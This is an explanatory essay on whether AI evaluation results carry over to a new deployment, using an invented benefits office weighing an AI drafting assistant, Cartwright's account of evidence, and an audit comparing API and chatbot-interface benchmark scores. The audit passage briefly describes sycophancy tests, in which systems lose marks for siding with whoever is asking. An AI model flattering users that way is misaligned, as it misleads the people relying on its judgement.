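# From evaluation results to a new deployment: how to tell whether a finding will hold in a different setting

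## What a test result establishes and what a deployment decision needs

External validity is the extent to which a study's conclusion holds in other settings. It matters whenever someone acts on other people's research, as when a hospital considers a drug trial from another country, or an employer considers tests of an AI system that used staff and tasks other than its own. The psychologist Donald Campbell distinguished internal from external validity in 1957, and philosophers, statisticians and social scientists have argued ever since about what must be true for a result from one setting to hold in another.

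Suppose a city benefits office must decide whether to adopt an AI assistant that drafts replies to claimants' letters. The assistant works from the letter and the case file, and a caseworker checks each draft, corrects it where necessary and sends it. Six other offices have tried the assistant, and each reported that it helped. The office with the fullest report stated that 82% of the drafts were accurate and that its caseworkers settled more cases correctly with the assistant than without it. The manager of the city office has no reason to doubt these reports, but she needs to know whether the assistant would help in her own office, which none of them covers.

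A test's *study setting* is the people, tasks, equipment and organisation involved in it, so the manager has six study settings. The *target setting* is the particular place, time and use for which someone wants a prediction, which here is the city office in the year after it switches the assistant on. *Warrant* is the justification that evidence gives for believing a claim. The six reports may give strong warrant for claims about the six offices they cover but very little for a claim about the city office.

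### Internal, construct and external validity

Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, treat a causal finding as a sentence of the form "α causes β in γ", where α is the cause, β the effect and γ the surrounding conditions. In their example, also invented, a laboratory mails postcards to people whom a Californian court has summoned for jury service. Half get a plain reminder and half get a card that threatens fines or imprisonment. Turnout is 10% higher in the second group, and the laboratory announces that enforcement messages cause juror turnout. It then repeats the experiment in the richer county next door and finds no effect.

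The laboratory concludes that affluence blunts the threat, but other explanations are possible. People who already meant to appear may have happened to get the threatening card more often. In that case the first study lacked *internal validity*, which a study has when the difference it finds really comes from the cause the researchers varied. Or the threatening card may have worked because it was longer than the other, or the clerk may have recorded excused absences as attendance. Those would be failures of *construct validity*, the extent to which a test measures what its users say it measures. In an experiment, the same concern applies to the cause, which researchers can also mislabel. The problem is one of *external validity* only if the claim is true of the first county and false of the second.

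Campbell ranked internal validity first, calling it "the prior and indispensable consideration". The usual defence is that nobody can learn anything from a confounded experiment. Esterling and colleagues reply that internal validity alone supports only the claim that whatever the researchers did, at that time and place, affected whatever they measured. Their reply is persuasive from the manager's position, since she needs to know what the researchers did before she can buy it.

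Construct validity is a particular problem in AI testing. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Bean and colleagues screened 46,114 articles from six major research venues and examined 445 articles on benchmarks in detail. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or no definition, and slightly under half came without any argument or evidence that they measured it. In the benefits office, "accurate" needs a clear definition. A draft might count as accurate because it cites the right regulation or because the claimant ended up with the right amount of money, and either can happen without the other.

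### What can differ between one setting and another

Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, distinguish two tasks that researchers often confuse. *Generalizability* is about whether a finding holds in the population the sample came from, and *transportability* is about whether it holds in a different population. If a state agency tried the assistant in six of its forty offices and wanted to know about all forty, it would be generalising. The city office is outside the group that produced the six reports, so its manager faces a transportability problem, which is usually harder. One reason, given in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021), is that statistical adjustment cannot correct for a feature on which the study sample and the target do not overlap at all. A trial run only in teaching hospitals has no data on how being a community clinic changes the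 result. Likewise, if all six offices serve small towns, reweighting their data cannot reveal the effect of being in a city.

The standard checklist of what may differ has four entries, and Findley and colleagues trace it to Cronbach and Shapiro (1982):

- *Units* are the people or things that the study observed. The city office may get far more disputed housing claims than any of the six.
- *Treatments* are what the study introduced. All six offices may have written "AI assistant with human review" and meant different versions of the software and very different amounts of checking.
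- *Outcomes* are the results that the researchers measured. One office may have counted a case as correctly settled if no appeal arrived within a month, while another had a supervisor reread the file.
- *Settings*, in a narrower sense than in "study setting", are the surroundings in which the data arose, such as the local rules and the workload.

Findley and colleagues add time, because every prediction concerns some future state of the target, and mechanisms, because in their view external validity is at bottom a matter of whether a mechanism travels. They also write down what happens to an estimate when the entries differ:

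$$\hat{\delta}_S = \delta_P + b_{S1} + b_{S2} + b_P + b_V$$

The left side is the difference that the study found between the treated and untreated groups. The term $\delta_P$ is the true average effect in the population the reader cares about, and the other terms are errors. The error $b_{S1}$ arises if, for example, an office gives the assistant to its best caseworkers, who would get better results even if the assistant did nothing. The result also contains $b_{S2}$ if those caseworkers stood to gain more from the assistant than the others did. The error $b_P$ arises when the cases and offices in the study respond differently from those outside it, and $b_V$ arises when the treatment or outcome in the study is not quite the one the reader has in mind.

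A well-run randomised trial removes the first two errors, apart from chance, but leaves $b_P$ and $b_V$ unchanged. Findley and colleagues conclude that there is no reason in advance to think the second pair less harmful than the first. That is right, but the equation does not show how large the second pair usually is. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) defends the more traditional view that internal validity takes priority, but it also accepts that no study design, randomised or not, can guarantee external validity.

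### Score claims and effect claims

The most complete of the six reports contains two kinds of finding. The first, that 82% of the drafts were accurate, is a *score claim*, which describes how well a system performs. The second, that caseworkers settled more cases correctly, is an *effect claim*, which describes what changes when an office introduces the system, compared with not introducing it.

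An invented example shows how an assistant's accuracy score can be a poor guide to how many cases an office settles correctly. Suppose that in the office with the fullest report, caseworkers settle 800 of 1,000 cases correctly without the assistant. With it, they receive 820 accurate drafts and 180 faulty ones. They correctly settle 95% of the cases with accurate drafts (779) and 40% of those with faulty drafts (72), for a total of 851, a gain of 51. In a second office, the drafts are just as accurate and the unaided staff just as good, but a heavier workload leaves so little time for checking that caseworkers correctly settle only 15% of the cases with faulty drafts (27). The total drops to 806, a gain of only 6, although the score is the same. In a third office, with more unusual cases, only 740 drafts in 1,000 may be accurate, but if caseworkers there correctly settle 60% of the cases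 with faulty drafts and still 95% of the rest, the total is 859.

So a score claim fails to carry over when the new cases are harder or easier than the old ones, or when the new office grades drafts by a different standard. An effect claim can fail for the same reasons, but it also depends on what people do with the output and how well they managed before they had the assistant. Time for checking the drafts is a support factor, a condition the assistant needs to produce its effect, and a test of the drafts alone would not reveal it.

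Experiments with real users have found gaps of this sort. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe a preregistered study in which Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios. Language models did well when tested alone, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than a control group that used its ordinary resources. The two groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do next. Users left out information, the models misread what users wrote, and users did not always follow good advice. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to the American food-assistance programme SNAP, cites a randomised trial in a setting closer to the benefits office, where a chatbot helped caseworkers. It could help them answer factual questions when it was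 accurate, but how best to combine chatbots and caseworkers remained a crucial question.

Even a direct test of the effect supports conclusions only about the setup and outcome that were tested. Mukundan and colleagues point out that a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis supports the combination of model, clinicians and workflow that the researchers tried. If clinicians caught the model's errors, part of the benefit came from them. Mukundan and colleagues also warn that a trial in which AI summaries cut the time doctors spend on paperwork shows a gain in efficiency, but doesn't show whether the summaries preserve the clinical meaning.

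### When a result elsewhere is evidence here

In *Evidence, External Validity and Explanatory Relevance*, the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright asks what could make a trial result relevant to a prediction about another place. She distinguishes the study conclusion, that the outcome was more probable with the treatment than without it in the study population, from the target conclusion, that the same holds in the target population with the treatment as people there would implement it. Neither fact explains the other. The success of six offices is not why a caseworker in the seventh would settle more cases correctly. Cartwright takes from the philosopher Peter Achinstein the idea that one fact is evidence for another only if an explanatory link connects them. So if the study conclusion is evidence for the target conclusion, it must be because something helps to explain both.

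To find that something, she writes out what would have to be true for the target conclusion to hold for the same reason as the study conclusion:

1. The same causes govern the outcome in the target as in the study, and they combine in the same way.
2. The target contains at least some of the kinds of case in which the treatment helped.
3. In cases of those kinds, the treatment raises the chance of the outcome.
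4. Any harm that the treatment does in other kinds of case is too small to cancel the gain.

Only the third item, the *shared principle*, is also part of the explanation of the study result. It is a causal generalisation that is true in both settings, and it is the only item the six reports can support. The other three are about the city office, and someone has to check whether they are true there.

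She compares this to predicting the colour of a bird on a river when you have seen many white swans. Those sightings help if the bird is a swan, but if you know it isn't, they are worthless, however many you have. Similarly, a seventh favourable report would add nothing for the manager if the assistant helped only with simple change-of-address letters and her claimants already make those changes on a website.

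Each of the three remaining conditions can fail in ordinary ways. The first can fail because two populations can differ in causal structure. Cartwright notes that even the toasters on sale in Oxford differ in this way, so anyone who assumes that two human populations share a causal structure should have a reason. The second can fail because introducing a policy can itself change the mix of causes. California reduced class sizes so quickly that the need for teachers doubled within a year while the supply of trained ones did not, and worse teaching offset the benefit of smaller classes. The fourth can fail if many of the city office's claimants write in a language in which the assistant's drafts are fluent but wrong.

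Cartwright adds that the probability that a result is relevant should be no higher than the probability that these remaining conditions all hold. If the manager put them at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and had no reason to think them connected, she should give a probability of at most about 0.5 (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7) that the six reports bear on her decision in this way. *A Theory of Evidence for Evidence-Based Policy* (Cartwright and Stegenga, 2011) compares such an argument to a towing chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. An argument with several uncertain links is a little weaker than that, since 0.5 is below the lowest of the three figures. This limit applies only to the relevance of the reports, and the assistant might still help the city office for some reason that played no part in the other six.

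Better studies do not fix this kind of weak link. Cartwright and Stegenga distinguish the quality of evidence (whether a finding is credible) from its relevance (whether it bears on the prediction). They object that official ranking schemes assess quality rigorously but leave users to improvise when judging relevance. For example, centuries of study support the claim that magnets lift things, but anyone would still check what is in a heap of rubbish before renting an industrial magnet to clear it.

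Cartwright sums this up in a maxim: "It's not evidence for us unless we have evidence that it's evidence." She grants that the maxim can create a regress. If the manager supports the second condition with a count of her office's cases by type, she needs some reason to think that its categories match those of the six offices, then a reason to trust that reason, and so on. Cartwright answers that people have to stop somewhere, but that the stopping point should be reasonable and defensible. Someone who wants to know whether a security camera is working can glance at the monitor, even though thieves in heist films fake what monitors show. She thinks a practitioner judging a study's credibility can generally stop at a high rating from a body such as the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical trials.

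That answer works better for credibility than for relevance, because no such body certifies that a finding is relevant to a particular office. The manager has to decide for herself where to stop. She could defend stopping at a sample of two hundred recent cases sorted by someone who has read the six reports, but not at a vendor's assurance that benefits offices are all much alike.

Cartwright goes further and argues that the gaps in knowledge that lead researchers to choose a randomised trial also make its results practically useless for prediction. Researchers value these trials most when they suspect that many causes of the outcome are unknown to them, and nobody can check whether unknown causes are also present in the target. Her conclusion seems too strong. A manager can have indirect grounds for thinking that unknown requirements are met, for instance if the assistant helped in six offices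 with little else in common. Those grounds may be weak, but Cartwright's own standard of a reasonable stopping point allows them.

How much the manager must establish also depends on what she wants to conclude. In *Evidence*, a collection of her papers, Cartwright gives two conditions for expecting an effect of the same size as in the study: the policy must play the same causal role in both places, and the factors that help it must be equally common, on average, in both. In *Knowing what we are talking about*, Cartwright (2013) requires less for predicting only that the policy will produce the outcome in the new setting. The policy must be able to play the same causal role there, and some individuals must have a complete set of the factors it needs. In either case, a result counts as evidence only relative to something further, which *Evidence* identifies as a sound argument that uses the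 result as an essential premise. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly asks researchers who use machine-learning benchmarks to state the conclusion they mean to draw from a score, together with conditions that, added to the measurement, imply it.

To build that argument, the city office first has to state exactly what it expects the assistant to change. It then has to decide whether the six reports concern one thing or several, and see how much conditions varied among them. Next, it has to find out what the gains depended on and what form those conditions would take in its own office. It can then adjust the numbers to its own mix of cases and check the prediction on site.

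## Stating the claim about the new setting

"The assistant will help our office" is too vague for the manager to check against the six reports. If letters went out faster in one office but more claimants appealed, she could count that office as evidence for or against the claim. Before she weighs the reports, she needs to write down what would have to happen, and to whom, for her claim to be true.

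### The parts of a claim

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains a template sentence for reporting results that she can adapt. It gives 33 guidelines for experiments in which researchers randomly give some people access to an AI system and compare them with people who lack it. In the template, a researcher fills in the people and the task, the kind of access they had, the outcome, the size of the change with its confidence interval, the comparison and the period. The template ends with a warning that any wider conclusion needs further evidence. A finding that does not fit the template is usually overstated.

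A prediction needs the same entries, and it also needs the place and the exact configuration of the system. The manager's entries, all invented, might be these:

| Part of the claim | Entry for the city office |
|---|---|
| System and configuration | Version 3 of the assistant, with access to the letter, the case file and the current regulations, but not to the web |
| Users | The office's own caseworkers, after a day's training, who check every draft against the case file |
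| Tasks | Replies to all claimants' letters except those in fraud investigations |
| Place and time | The city office, in the twelve months after it switches the assistant on |
| Outcome | Cases settled correctly, which means that a supervisor who rereads the file agrees with the payment and the reasons |
| Comparison | The same caseworkers with their present letter templates and no AI system |
| Size of the change | At least 20 more correct settlements in every 1,000 cases |

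She claims that in its first year with version 3, the city office will correctly settle at least 20 more cases per 1,000 than it would have with its current templates. She chose 20 because a smaller gain would not pay for the licence.

The comparison is easy to get wrong. If some caseworkers already paste letters into a free chatbot, some of the work done without the assistant is still done with AI, and the gain from buying the assistant will be smaller than the table implies. The guidelines list this problem among the threats to a trial, since people in the comparison group may use AI on their own. They also advise researchers to describe participants' expertise and experience with AI, and to keep to one version of the model throughout. The manager cannot stop the vendor from updating the assistant in June, so she has to decide whether her claim still applies after an update. The guidelines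 acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research, but the template is still useful to her as a list of things she might have left out.

The outcome needs the most thought. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a *criterion*, which people can measure directly, from a *construct*, an abstract quality such as reasoning ability that people can only infer from other measurements. "Cases settled correctly", as the table defines it, is a criterion, and "better service" is a construct. If an AI system solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems, concluding that it can answer textbook linear algebra questions is a fairly short step. Concluding that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert is a much longer step, because expert reasoning also takes common sense and an awareness of one's own thinking, which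 the problems hardly test.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a summary for policymakers by the same research group, reduces the group's method to three questions: what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. The manager's table contains the answer to the first. The second is often harder to answer than it looks, because people use one AI system's name for several different things.

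### Model, product and product in use

A *model* is the trained network that produces text. A *product* is a model plus whatever the developer has built around it, such as hidden instructions, a search of the customer's documents, and filters that block certain replies. The *product in use* also includes the people who work with it and their procedures. The score in the vendor's brochure may be for the model, while the manager's claim is about the product in use.

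The same fault in a model can have different consequences depending on the system built around it. In an example from *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, a model on its own might invent a historical fact. In a customer-service chatbot, it might invent a refund policy, and in a system that can take actions, it might pay out the wrong refund. The guide recommends that testers reproduce the product's tools, filters and memory, and access the product the same way its users do.

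It gives the API as an example of such access. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another, and researchers like it because they can send thousands of questions automatically. It is the right channel for testing a product that uses the API. But most people use chatbots through a web page or an app, and for those, tests through the API may give the wrong answer.

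### An audit of APIs and chat interfaces

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, measured how wrong it can be to apply API scores to chatbot interfaces. They put identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the web interface and the API, pairing each of the seven systems they tested with the closest model its provider offered through the API.

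The questions came from nine benchmarks. Six test general knowledge and reasoning, and for these the researchers used a short version that keeps the 858 most informative of 28,659 questions. The other three test social bias, factual knowledge across many fields, and sycophancy, the tendency to side with whoever is asking. In the sycophancy test, a system reads two versions of a personal dispute, with the moral position reversed in the second, and loses marks if it sides with the writer both times. The researchers ran every question five times through each channel between March and May 2026.

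They took several precautions so that other differences would not be mistaken for an effect of the channel. They sent each question through both channels within seconds, in case a provider updated its model between the two. All requests came from one network, and all accounts with a given provider had the same type of subscription. They switched off memory and chat history, started each run with a clean browser profile and opened a new chat for every question. They also switched off web search and other tools, except in Gemini. They could not do so there, so they told the system not to search. They stripped the formatting from the answers and graded both sets by the same procedure.

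Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. *Test-retest agreement*, the probability that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong, was 96.9% through the API and 94.8% through the interface, a gap of 2.1 points. All seven systems did better through the API on both measures, by varying amounts:

| System | API advantage in accuracy (points) | API advantage in test-retest agreement (points) |
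|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | between 1.9 and 4.6 | 0.9 |

For comparison, GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 differed by an average of 4.5 points when both ran through the API. So for GPT 5.4 Thinking, the choice of channel mattered about as much as the choice between two model versions.

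Subtracting 3.4 points from an API score is not a sound correction, because the gaps on individual benchmarks varied far more than the averages. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points lower on sycophancy through the interface than through the API, while GPT 5.3 Instant scored 2.4 points higher on social bias. For the five systems whose hidden instructions have circulated publicly, the typical gap on a single benchmark was 6.5 points in either direction.

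The ranking of the systems also changed. The correlation between the API and interface rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. It was only 0.11 on a general-knowledge test where every system scored between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on the test of factual knowledge, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%. The low figure is partly noise, because chance alone will reorder systems with nearly equal scores. A buyer can still conclude that a large lead is more likely than a small one to hold when the channel changes, though even a 5-point lead may not. On a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by 5.1 points through the API but scored slightly lower than it in the interface.

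Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the interface. They first added the circulated copies of the hidden instructions to their API requests. Test-retest agreement dropped from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the interface's level, but the typical accuracy gap only narrowed from 6.5 points to 6.4. Next, they varied the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words, and accuracy did not change significantly in any of the eight combinations of four models and two benchmarks. Varying how long the models could reason made a significant difference in only one of the eight. The circulated instructions may be incomplete or out of date, so an exact copy might have matched the interface better, but outside testers do not have one.

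The audit's main limitation is that providers generally do not reveal which checkpoint, or saved version of a model, answers a request in the interface, so some of the gap may come from a different model and not from the layers around it. This makes little difference to a buyer, who cannot check the checkpoint either and must use whatever answers the interface gives. The other limits matter more to the manager. The audit covered one type of subscription per provider and used standard test questions, not long conversations or benefit claims, so she cannot use it to estimate how large the gap would be for her assistant. It does give her a reason to ask the vendor and the six offices exactly what they tested.

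### When a score is enough for a decision

Even an accurate score for the right product may not settle whether to buy it. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, state precisely when it does. Write $E(s)$ for the evidence that a benchmark records about a candidate $s$, and $D(s)$ for the right action to take with that candidate. The benchmark is complete for the decision if, for every pair of candidates,

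$$E(s_1) = E(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; D(s_1) = D(s_2)$$

A rule can determine the right action from the recorded evidence if and only if all candidates with the same evidence call for the same action.

Suppose, in the same invented case, that one office tries two assistants that each produce 820 accurate drafts in 1,000. The first assistant's errors are obvious and the second's look plausible, so caseworkers correct fewer of the second's errors. The office could then gain 51 correct settlements with the first assistant and only 6 with the second, as large a difference as the one between the two offices with different workloads. A manager who needs a gain of 20 should buy the first assistant but not the second, even though their accuracy scores are identical.

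Further analysis of the scores cannot separate the two, because a confidence interval or ranking calculated from the same evidence will be the same for both. The manager needs a new measurement, such as the share of faulty drafts that caseworkers correct.

Mansouri and Arai simulated candidates with several properties. The benchmark measured some of these properties, but success in deployment depended partly on others. They then used *conformal prediction*, a method that puts a range around each prediction and uses past errors to set its width, so that the range contains the true value a chosen share of the time, in this case 95%. The ranges contained the true benchmark value 94.98% of the time, but they contained the true deployment value, which the benchmark had not measured, only 10.07% of the time. When they set the ranges using measurements of the deployment quantity instead, the ranges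 contained its true value 94.42% of the time.

The reason is visible in their formula for the largest possible error:

$$|Y - \hat{y}| \le \delta + Rg$$

Here $Y$ is the result in deployment and $\hat{y}$ is the prediction from the benchmark. $\delta$ is the benchmark's own error, $g$ measures how much the benchmark misses of what matters in deployment, and $R$ is how much candidates with identical benchmark results can differ in what the benchmark misses. A perfect benchmark reduces $\delta$ to zero but does not change $Rg$. In the simulation, a perfect benchmark was enough to determine the right action for every candidate when $g$ was 0, for 69.9% of them when $g$ was 0.5, and for 45.4% when $g$ was 1.

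A simulation like this can prove that a well-calibrated prediction of one quantity may be nearly useless as a prediction of another, but it cannot show how often that happens, because the researchers chose how much the benchmark would miss. The drop to 10.07% is therefore not an estimate of what a buyer of AI systems should expect.

Their results with real data suggest that the strict condition can also make a problem look worse than it is. In Tox21, a public collection of laboratory tests on chemicals, they treated seven tests as the evidence and an eighth as the decision. When they grouped compounds with identical results on the seven, 97.9% of the groups contained compounds with different results on the eighth. Yet a policy of choosing the majority result in each group was wrong for only 1.19% of compounds, since a single differing compound is enough to make a group count toward the 97.9%.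 In JARVIS, a collection of data on materials, a similar policy was wrong 20.3% of the time.

The researchers then ran the missing test on every candidate they could not clearly decide on from its group, and errors fell to 0.027% in Tox21 and 0.128% in JARVIS. In Tox21 this meant testing more than 99% of the compounds, which was worthwhile only if a test cost less than 1.18% as much as a wrong decision. In JARVIS the limit was 20.7%. The manager can reason the same way about a trial to measure how many faulty drafts her caseworkers correct. If a bad contract would cost the office £200,000 and the trial would cut the chance of signing one by ten percentage points, the trial is worth up to £20,000.

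### Recording where a result applies

Engineers of automated vehicles have a formal way to limit a claim to certain conditions. A vehicle's *operational design domain* is the conditions in which its maker intends it to drive itself, such as particular areas, roads, weather and traffic. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the domain is part of any claim about the vehicle's safety, not a qualification to add afterwards.

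California's disengagement reports record occasions during testing when automated driving stops and a human takes over. A company may have few disengagements because its system is good or because it tests on easy roads, and the state agency that publishes the reports did not design them for comparing companies. National crash reports give the number of crashes without the distance driven. A study of Waymo's driverless cars avoided this problem by relating crashes to 7.14 million miles of driving, but its comparison with human drivers still depends on whether the humans drove in similar places and conditions.

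Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before they interpret the data. The contract would specify the capability in question, the number of opportunities for failure, the domain, how events enter the record and who controls the data. The proposal is conceptual, and Lin and colleagues leave open how well it would work outside driving.

A domain would be useful in the benefits office because the manager can enforce it. She could restrict the assistant to letters in English about housing or a change of address, and have caseworkers answer the rest as they do now. That would make her claim easier to support, but it would also limit the benefit. If such letters made up 600 of every 1,000 cases, and the assistant added 50 correct settlements per 1,000 of them, the gain for the whole office would be 30 per 1,000 cases, which is more than the 20 she needs. If they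 made up only 300 of every 1,000 cases, the gain would be 15, which is too small to justify the purchase.

To compare her claim with existing results, she also needs to know the test conditions, which public records rarely include. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that collects published AI test results in a standard format and shows what is missing. The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Each card shows whether someone could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether it is comparable with other reports. The tool also traces each score to the part of the benchmark it came from. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced questions in one 500-question version of that benchmark.

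In the collection, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold.

Some missing settings matter more than others. Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, is one of the settings most often missing, but Wang and colleagues found that varying it had no significant effect on accuracy. The channel through which testers reached the system made more difference in their audit, and they ask for benchmark reports to state it. Even a complete card describes only the study, so the manager has to describe her own office herself.

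### Whether a specific claim is too narrow

A sceptic might say that the manager has now defined her claim so narrowly that no evidence can bear on it. Nobody has observed the city office next year with version 3 of the assistant, and nobody will before she decides. The sceptic would recommend a more general claim, such as "the assistant helps benefits offices", which six reports support.

With the general claim, she still has to decide about one office, and she would be assuming that it is like the other six without having said which similarities matter. The specific claim lets her see where each study differs from her own case and ask which differences matter, even if no study matches the claim in every detail.

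Salaudeen and colleagues make a similar point about tests that fall short of what people want from them. Quoting the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, they write that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A claim needs stronger evidence the further it is from what was measured. Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To conclude from a GPQA score that a system can answer questions of this kind, one only needs to check that the set covers the subjects properly and that the result holds for other such questions. To conclude that the system would do well in a doctoral qualifying exam, one needs evidence that GPQA scores predict exam scores. A conclusion about scientific reasoning in general also requires an account of what such reasoning is and how it relates to other abilities.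 A test that fails to support the last conclusion may still support the first, so discarding it would be a waste. Similarly, the 82% accuracy score can be good evidence about the drafts in one office even though it does not establish a gain in another.

The manager can also describe the new setting specifically but predict only a minimum result. "At least 20 more" is much easier to support than "51 more", and it is just as useful for her decision. Cartwright's conditions imply that predicting that a policy will have some effect in a new place takes less evidence than predicting an effect of the same size.

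The sceptic is right that too much detail does harm. If the manager included the colour of the office walls in her claim, she would have an excuse to ignore good studies. A detail belongs in the claim if she has reason to think that changing it could change her decision. She will not get this right the first time, because she does not yet know what the gains in the other offices depended on, and Salaudeen and colleagues expect any such claim to be revised several times. She may have to decide, for example, whether the version number matters. If four of the six offices used version 2, she could dismiss their reports as evidence about a different product or treat versions 2 and 3 as the same for her purposes, but she needs a reason for either choice.

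## Grouping test results under one description

If the manager treats versions 2 and 3 of the assistant as the same product, she is describing them by what they have in common and ignoring their differences. Anyone who combines studies has to do this, because no two studies do exactly the same thing. The six offices differ in their software, staff, letters and ways of checking, so she can count their reports together only under an *abstract description*. This is a general label that covers many arrangements, such as "an AI assistant drafts replies and caseworkers check them". A *concrete description* states what people did in one setting, in enough detail for someone else to act on it.

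A label leaves out the details that differ among the cases it covers, and one of those details may have produced the result. Suppose caseworkers in the most successful office read the case file before looking at the draft, so a fluent draft was less likely to mislead them. The label "caseworkers check the drafts" is true of that office, but it omits the practice the manager would most want to copy.

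### The ladder of abstraction

Cartwright compares choosing a label to climbing a ladder of abstraction, and gives an example from physics. A body moving on a sphere, subject only to inertia, follows a great circle, which is a circle as large as the sphere allows, like the equator. On a sphere, a great circle is also a geodesic, the shortest path between two points, so both descriptions are true of the motion. On a flat plane, the body moves in a straight line, which is a geodesic but not a great circle. Someone who had studied only spheres could therefore correctly predict motion on a plane from "bodies follow geodesics" but not from "bodies follow great circles."

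A more abstract description is generally true in more places, so it is more likely to cover both the study and the target. But it also covers many cases that nobody has examined. Observations on spheres fit both "bodies follow geodesics" and "bodies follow paths that lead back to where they started" equally well, but the second description is false on a plane. We cannot tell from the sphere data which of the two will hold elsewhere.

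Cartwright therefore advises, "Don't commit to anything more than you need." She applies this even to physics, where she prefers many detailed laws that explain particular results over a few highly abstract ones.

The manager could describe the results from the six offices at several levels of generality. A narrow description is "version 3, with caseworkers checking each draft against the case file, increases correct settlements". A broader one is "AI drafting with checks by caseworkers increases correct settlements", and the broadest is "AI improves office work". If only two offices used version 3, the narrow description covers at most two of the reports. To use all six, she needs the middle description and a reason to think that the version makes little difference. Her decision doesn't require the broadest description, which would also commit her to claims about payroll and recruitment.

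She can also make the description too specific. One that names an office's job titles or software menus may be true only in that office. Planners made this kind of mistake with a nutrition programme in Bangladesh.

### Parenting classes for fathers

A phrase can be too abstract in one word and too concrete in another. British child-welfare services often press a child's carers to attend parenting classes, although attendance is not legally required. Cartwright considers a policy of making fathers attend.

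"Father" may be too abstract. It could mean the biological father, the mother's partner who lives with the child, or any man who looks after the child. The classes might help if the man who attends is with the child every day, but achieve nothing if he lives elsewhere and never provides care. In that case the reliable principle is about live-in carers, and a study that recorded only that "fathers attended" would combine them with men for whom the policy cannot work.

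"Compelling fathers", on the other hand, may be too concrete a description. Cultures in the UK differ widely in their views of a father's role in bringing up children. Making the father attend can inform a carer about how to help the child, humiliate him publicly, or do both at once, depending on the family. Because informing carers should help the child and humiliating them may do harm, there may be no dependable rule about what compelling fathers does.

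Suppose, for illustration, that the classes raise a child's score on a welfare scale by 5 points in families where the information matters most, and lower it by 5 points in families where the humiliation matters most. In a town where 60 of every 100 families are of the first type, the average effect is a gain of 1 point, while in a town with the proportions reversed, it is a loss of 1 point. Researchers could run excellent trials of "compelling fathers to attend parenting classes" in both towns and reach opposite conclusions.

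Cartwright offers this only as a possibility. The research she cites found that when services press parents to attend, outcomes vary with the parents' motives, but no one had explained why. If she is right, "father" should be replaced with a narrower description, such as "male carer who lives with the child", and "compelling" with the broader descriptions it falls under, so that informing and humiliating can be studied separately.

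### A procedure for grouping

The manager can turn this into a routine. In the invented case, suppose that every office reported "human review" of the assistant's drafts:

1. *List what each study concretely did.* In three offices, caseworkers checked each draft against the case file before sending it. In two, they read the draft without opening the file. In one, a supervisor inspected one letter in twenty after it had gone out.
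2. *Propose a label.* She tries "human review".
3. *State why each study is an instance of it.* In all six offices, a person read at least some of the assistant's letters. If she could not give a reason for one of them, she would leave that office out.
4. *Ask whether the members work by the same causal route.* A caseworker with the file open can catch a wrong income figure before the claimant sees it. One who reads only the draft can catch a rude sentence, but will probably miss the figure. The supervisor's inspection comes too late to correct the letter, though it may show which letters the assistant should not draft.
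5. *Ask whether the label tells anyone what to do.* An office that received the instruction "introduce human review" could adopt any of the three arrangements.
6. *Keep the label, split it or drop it.* She splits it, and groups only the three offices that checked drafts against the file.

Asking whether the same fault would stop every member of the group from working helps with the fourth step. Incomplete case files would ruin the check in three of the offices but would not affect the caseworkers who never open them, which suggests that the two checks work differently.

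Splitting leaves the manager with only three reports on the arrangement she plans, instead of six. If she split at every difference, she would have six groups of one and could learn nothing from any comparison. She should split only where she has some reason to think that a difference changes the result or what her staff would have to do.

The fifth step can rule out a label that is useful for other purposes. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) uses "responsible AI tools" for anything that helps people deal with ethical issues in developing and using AI. The label covers design playbooks, checklists, software that tests for unfairness, documentation templates and procedures for outside audits. This breadth suits a survey of the field, and the study, which covered 37 publications on 27 such tools, found that most evaluations tested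 whether a tool was easy to use and few tested whether it changed how people built AI. But a company that decided to "adopt a responsible AI tool" would not know whether to use a checklist or hire an auditor, and evidence that programmers find the checklist easy to use would tell it nothing about the audit.

### Whether AI makes programmers faster

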